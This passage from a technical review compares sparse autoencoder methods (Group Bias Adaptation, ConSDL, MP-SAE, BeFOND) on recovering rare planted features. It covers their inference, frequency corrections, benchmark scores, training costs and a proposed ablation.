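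This adds little computation, since the procedure tracks only each latent's number of firings and its largest input. But with batches of 512 samples, 50 updates cover only 25,600 samples. A latent at the lowest target fires 2.6 times on average in that period, and in about 8 per cent of such periods it does not fire at all. The procedure therefore sometimes raises the bias of a latent that is working correctly.

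The default groups also fit planted Zipfian data poorly. They are equal in size, which corresponds to a log-uniform distribution of frequencies. In Zipfian data, each time the frequency halves, the number of features at least that common doubles if the exponent is 1 and quadruples if it is 0.5. On the benchmark, the two lowest groups have targets of about 0.02 and 0.01 per cent, less than half the frequency of the rarest features, so a fifth of the latents would have to fire less often than any planted feature. An experimenter who knows the planted frequencies can set the lowest target just above the frequency of the rarest feature and make the lower groups larger.

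Chen and colleagues report that, on activations from the language models Qwen2.5-1.5B and Gemma2-2B, 99 per cent of latents stayed alive and results varied less between random seeds than with TopK. They also prove that a simpler form of bias adaptation recovers all features in data from their statistical model. None of this tests recovery of rare planted features when common ones are present.

The Zipf-based loss term in *Adaptive Sparse Allocation*, described earlier, also pushes the latents' firing rates towards an assumed frequency curve. With either method, a realistic histogram of firing rates is weak evidence that the autoencoder has recovered the true features, because training helped to produce that histogram.

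### How better inference helps rare features

Mistakes in inference, the step that computes a sample's activations, harm rare features more than common ones. As calculated earlier, a false-positive rate that barely affects a common feature can make most firings of a rare feature's latent false, and the decoder update uses every firing, true or false. False firings partly cancel because they come from different mixtures, but they add noise and bias the learned direction towards features that overlap with it.

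Many false firings occur because an ordinary encoder scores each latent separately. Vafaii and colleagues give the example of a wet lawn that could be due to rain or a sprinkler, each with a prior probability of 10 per cent. If the roof gives no clear evidence either way, rain and the sprinkler each have a probability of 29 per cent. If the roof is clearly wet, the probability of rain rises to 96 per cent and that of the sprinkler falls to 3 per cent, although the lawn looks the same. This effect is called explaining away. Vafaii and colleagues prove that an encoder which computes each latent from one fixed weighted sum of the input cannot reproduce these probabilities exactly when features overlap. In the example, the best such encoder lowered the sprinkler's probability only from 14 to 6 per cent.

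BeFOND computes activations by repeated updates rather than with an encoder. Latents that overlap suppress each other, so a latent fires only if the others have not already accounted for the evidence. When Vafaii and colleagues removed this interaction in a test with 4,096 latents and 256 dimensions, where the planted directions are very crowded, the direction match fell from 0.69 to 0.28. They kept the learning rate and the other main settings the same, so the drop is good evidence that the inference method matters, but the test doesn't separate rare features from common ones.

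The method of Choi and colleagues, called ConSDL, also improves inference but has no explicit correction for frequency. For each batch, it works as follows:

1. For every sample, it searches for a sparse set of activations with FISTA, an iterative algorithm. Each round takes a step that reduces the reconstruction error, subtracts a constant from every activation and sets negative results to zero.
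2. It keeps the latents selected in this way and estimates their strengths again without the sparsity penalty, which corrects the shrinkage.
3. It updates the decoder with the activations held fixed. An additional penalty discourages latents that fire on the same sample from pointing in similar directions.

The method's direction match was at least 0.92 in all 16 synthetic settings, including those with a Zipf exponent of 1, where TopK did far worse. The paper also reports near-perfect recovery of the activations.

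The average direction match of 0.92 means that ConSDL missed at most about 9 per cent of the features, if it learned each one either perfectly or no better than chance. Even if all the missed features were in the rarest quarter, it would have learned more than 60 per cent of that quarter. Good inference can therefore be enough to learn many rare features, at least when features fire independently. ConSDL has not been tested in this way on data with a feature hierarchy.

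Replacing the encoder with a search is not enough by itself. On activations from the language model Pythia-160M, Choi and colleagues compared versions of the method with 12,288 latents:

| Version | Dead latents | Near-duplicate latents | Direction match between seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse search only | 9,767 | 2,144 | 0.29 |
| With strengths estimated again | 0 | 3,191 | 0.84 |
| With the similarity penalty | 8,652 | 239 | 0.30 |
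| With both | 0 | 0 | 0.81 |

Estimating the strengths again prevented dead latents in this test, and the similarity penalty removed the duplicates. But the activations came from a real model, so the table doesn't show whether the recovered latents represented rare features.

Training ConSDL took about eight to ten times as long as training TopK on the same activations, depending on the width. Computing activations with the trained dictionary took roughly 20 times as long as with TopK. At the largest width, with 128 active latents, MP-SAEs took over 80 times as long as TopK to compute activations, because they select one latent per round.

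### BeFOND at full width

BeFOND combines iterative inference with the frequency correction. On the full-width benchmark, Vafaii and colleagues compared it with the designs in the earlier table and three others. One of these, the mean-field SAE, also computes activations iteratively but trains its decoder with Adam. Each score is the average of three runs.

| Method | L0 | Direction match | F1 | Rare F1 | Dead latents |
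|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 35 | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.52 | 149 |
| MP-SAE | 30 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.82 | 2 |
| Mean-field with Adam | 54 | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.73 | 570 |
| BeFOND | 36 | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.3 |

BeFOND scores best in every column that measures recovery, including in comparison with the modified designs. It also has the highest F1 and covers the most features in each fifth of the frequency range. Its number of active latents is close to the number of active features in the data, although no setting fixes this number directly.

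Surprisingly, the MP-SAE has a higher F1 for the rarest quarter of features than for all features together, even though it has no Fisher correction. Low frequency therefore can't be its main problem on this benchmark. MP-SAEs failed at exponents of 0.7 and above in Choi and colleagues' experiments, so this result may depend on the benchmark having no always-on features.

BeFOND's lead is much smaller with only 4,096 latents. Its direction match was 0.81, compared with 0.76 for the original Matryoshka SAE and 0.74 for JumpReLU. At full width, BeFOND rose to 0.90, while the Matryoshka SAE fell to 0.58 and JumpReLU to 0.48. We should expect this if BeFOND is better at learning the tail, since a narrow SAE mainly has to learn the common features. But the two older designs had fewer than 60 dead latents in the narrow test and thousands in the full-width one, so part of the difference comes from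 latents that never became useful.

A BeFOND latent counts as firing only when its estimated probability exceeds 0.5, while a latent in the encoder-based designs counts as firing at any activation above zero. Weak false firings therefore lower the F1 of the encoder-based designs but not that of BeFOND. The direction match doesn't depend on thresholds, and BeFOND leads the modified JumpReLU SAE by only 0.04 on that measure.

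BeFOND also treats each latent as either on or off, so it estimates whether a feature is present but has no separate variable for its strength. The published comparison doesn't include explained variance or coefficient correlation. A user who needs feature strengths would have to estimate them afterwards, for example by holding the selected latents fixed, as ConSDL does.

Vafaii and colleagues timed training on activations from Gemma-2-2B and found that BeFOND took 12 to 14 times as long as BatchTopK. For about one million tokens on eight GPUs, BeFOND took 33 seconds with 16,384 latents and 989 seconds with 524,288, while BatchTopK took 2.7 and 70 seconds. The mean-field SAE was about as fast as BatchTopK even though it used 20 rounds of inference. This suggests that much of BeFOND's extra time comes from the decoder correction and from fitting the starting values, although differences in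 software and batch size make the comparison inexact.

### Separating inference from frequency correction

One experiment tests the frequency correction directly. Vafaii and colleagues compared BeFOND with two variants. One kept BeFOND's inference but updated the decoder with the plain gradient, and the other used plain gradients for both inference and the decoder update. After 1,000 updates, BeFOND reached a direction match of 0.50 and a Rare F1 of 0.28, both higher than either variant reached after 100,000 updates.

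A hundredfold difference in speed fits the theorem but probably overstates the benefit over an ordinary SAE, because most SAEs use Adam, which already narrows the gap. The three versions also had different learning rates and other settings, each tuned separately. A comparison with Adam would be more relevant, and the comparison with the mean-field SAE comes closest. BeFOND's Rare F1 is 0.23 higher than the mean-field SAE's, but the two methods also differ in inference, including 200 rounds at test time for BeFOND and 20 for the mean-field SAE.

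The following table shows what each method changes and the best evidence that it helps with rare features. The evidence for the modified encoder-based SAEs and the MP-SAE comes from the BeFOND tests, which used them as comparison methods. The rest comes from tests by each method's own authors.

| Method | Better inference | Explicit use of frequency | Evidence on planted rare features |
|---|---|---|---|
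| Modified encoder-based SAEs | no | no, except BatchTopK's minimum firing rate | Rare F1 of 0.59 to 0.85 |
| Group Bias Adaptation | no | target firing rates | none with unequal frequencies |
| MP-SAE | yes | no | Rare F1 of 0.82 |
| ConSDL | yes | no | average direction match of at least 0.92 up to an exponent of 1 |
| BeFOND | yes | Fisher correction of the decoder updates | Rare F1 of 0.95 |

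Most of the improvement over the original encoder-based SAEs is possible without a frequency correction. The correction may account for some of the remaining gap between 0.85 and 0.95, and it probably shortens training, but the published tests don't show how much of the gap it explains. The theorem suggests that BeFOND's advantage grows with a heavier tail, but this remains unknown because BeFOND was tested at only one nominal exponent, 0.5.

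A clearer test would train four versions of the same SAE, pairing either a standard encoder or iterative inference with either Adam or the Fisher correction. All four would use the same width, number of active latents and training samples. Repeating the test at several exponents, on data without always-on features or a hierarchy, would show how much each component helps with the rarest quarter of features. If the correction works as the theorem predicts, its benefit should increase with the exponent and shrink as training gets longer.
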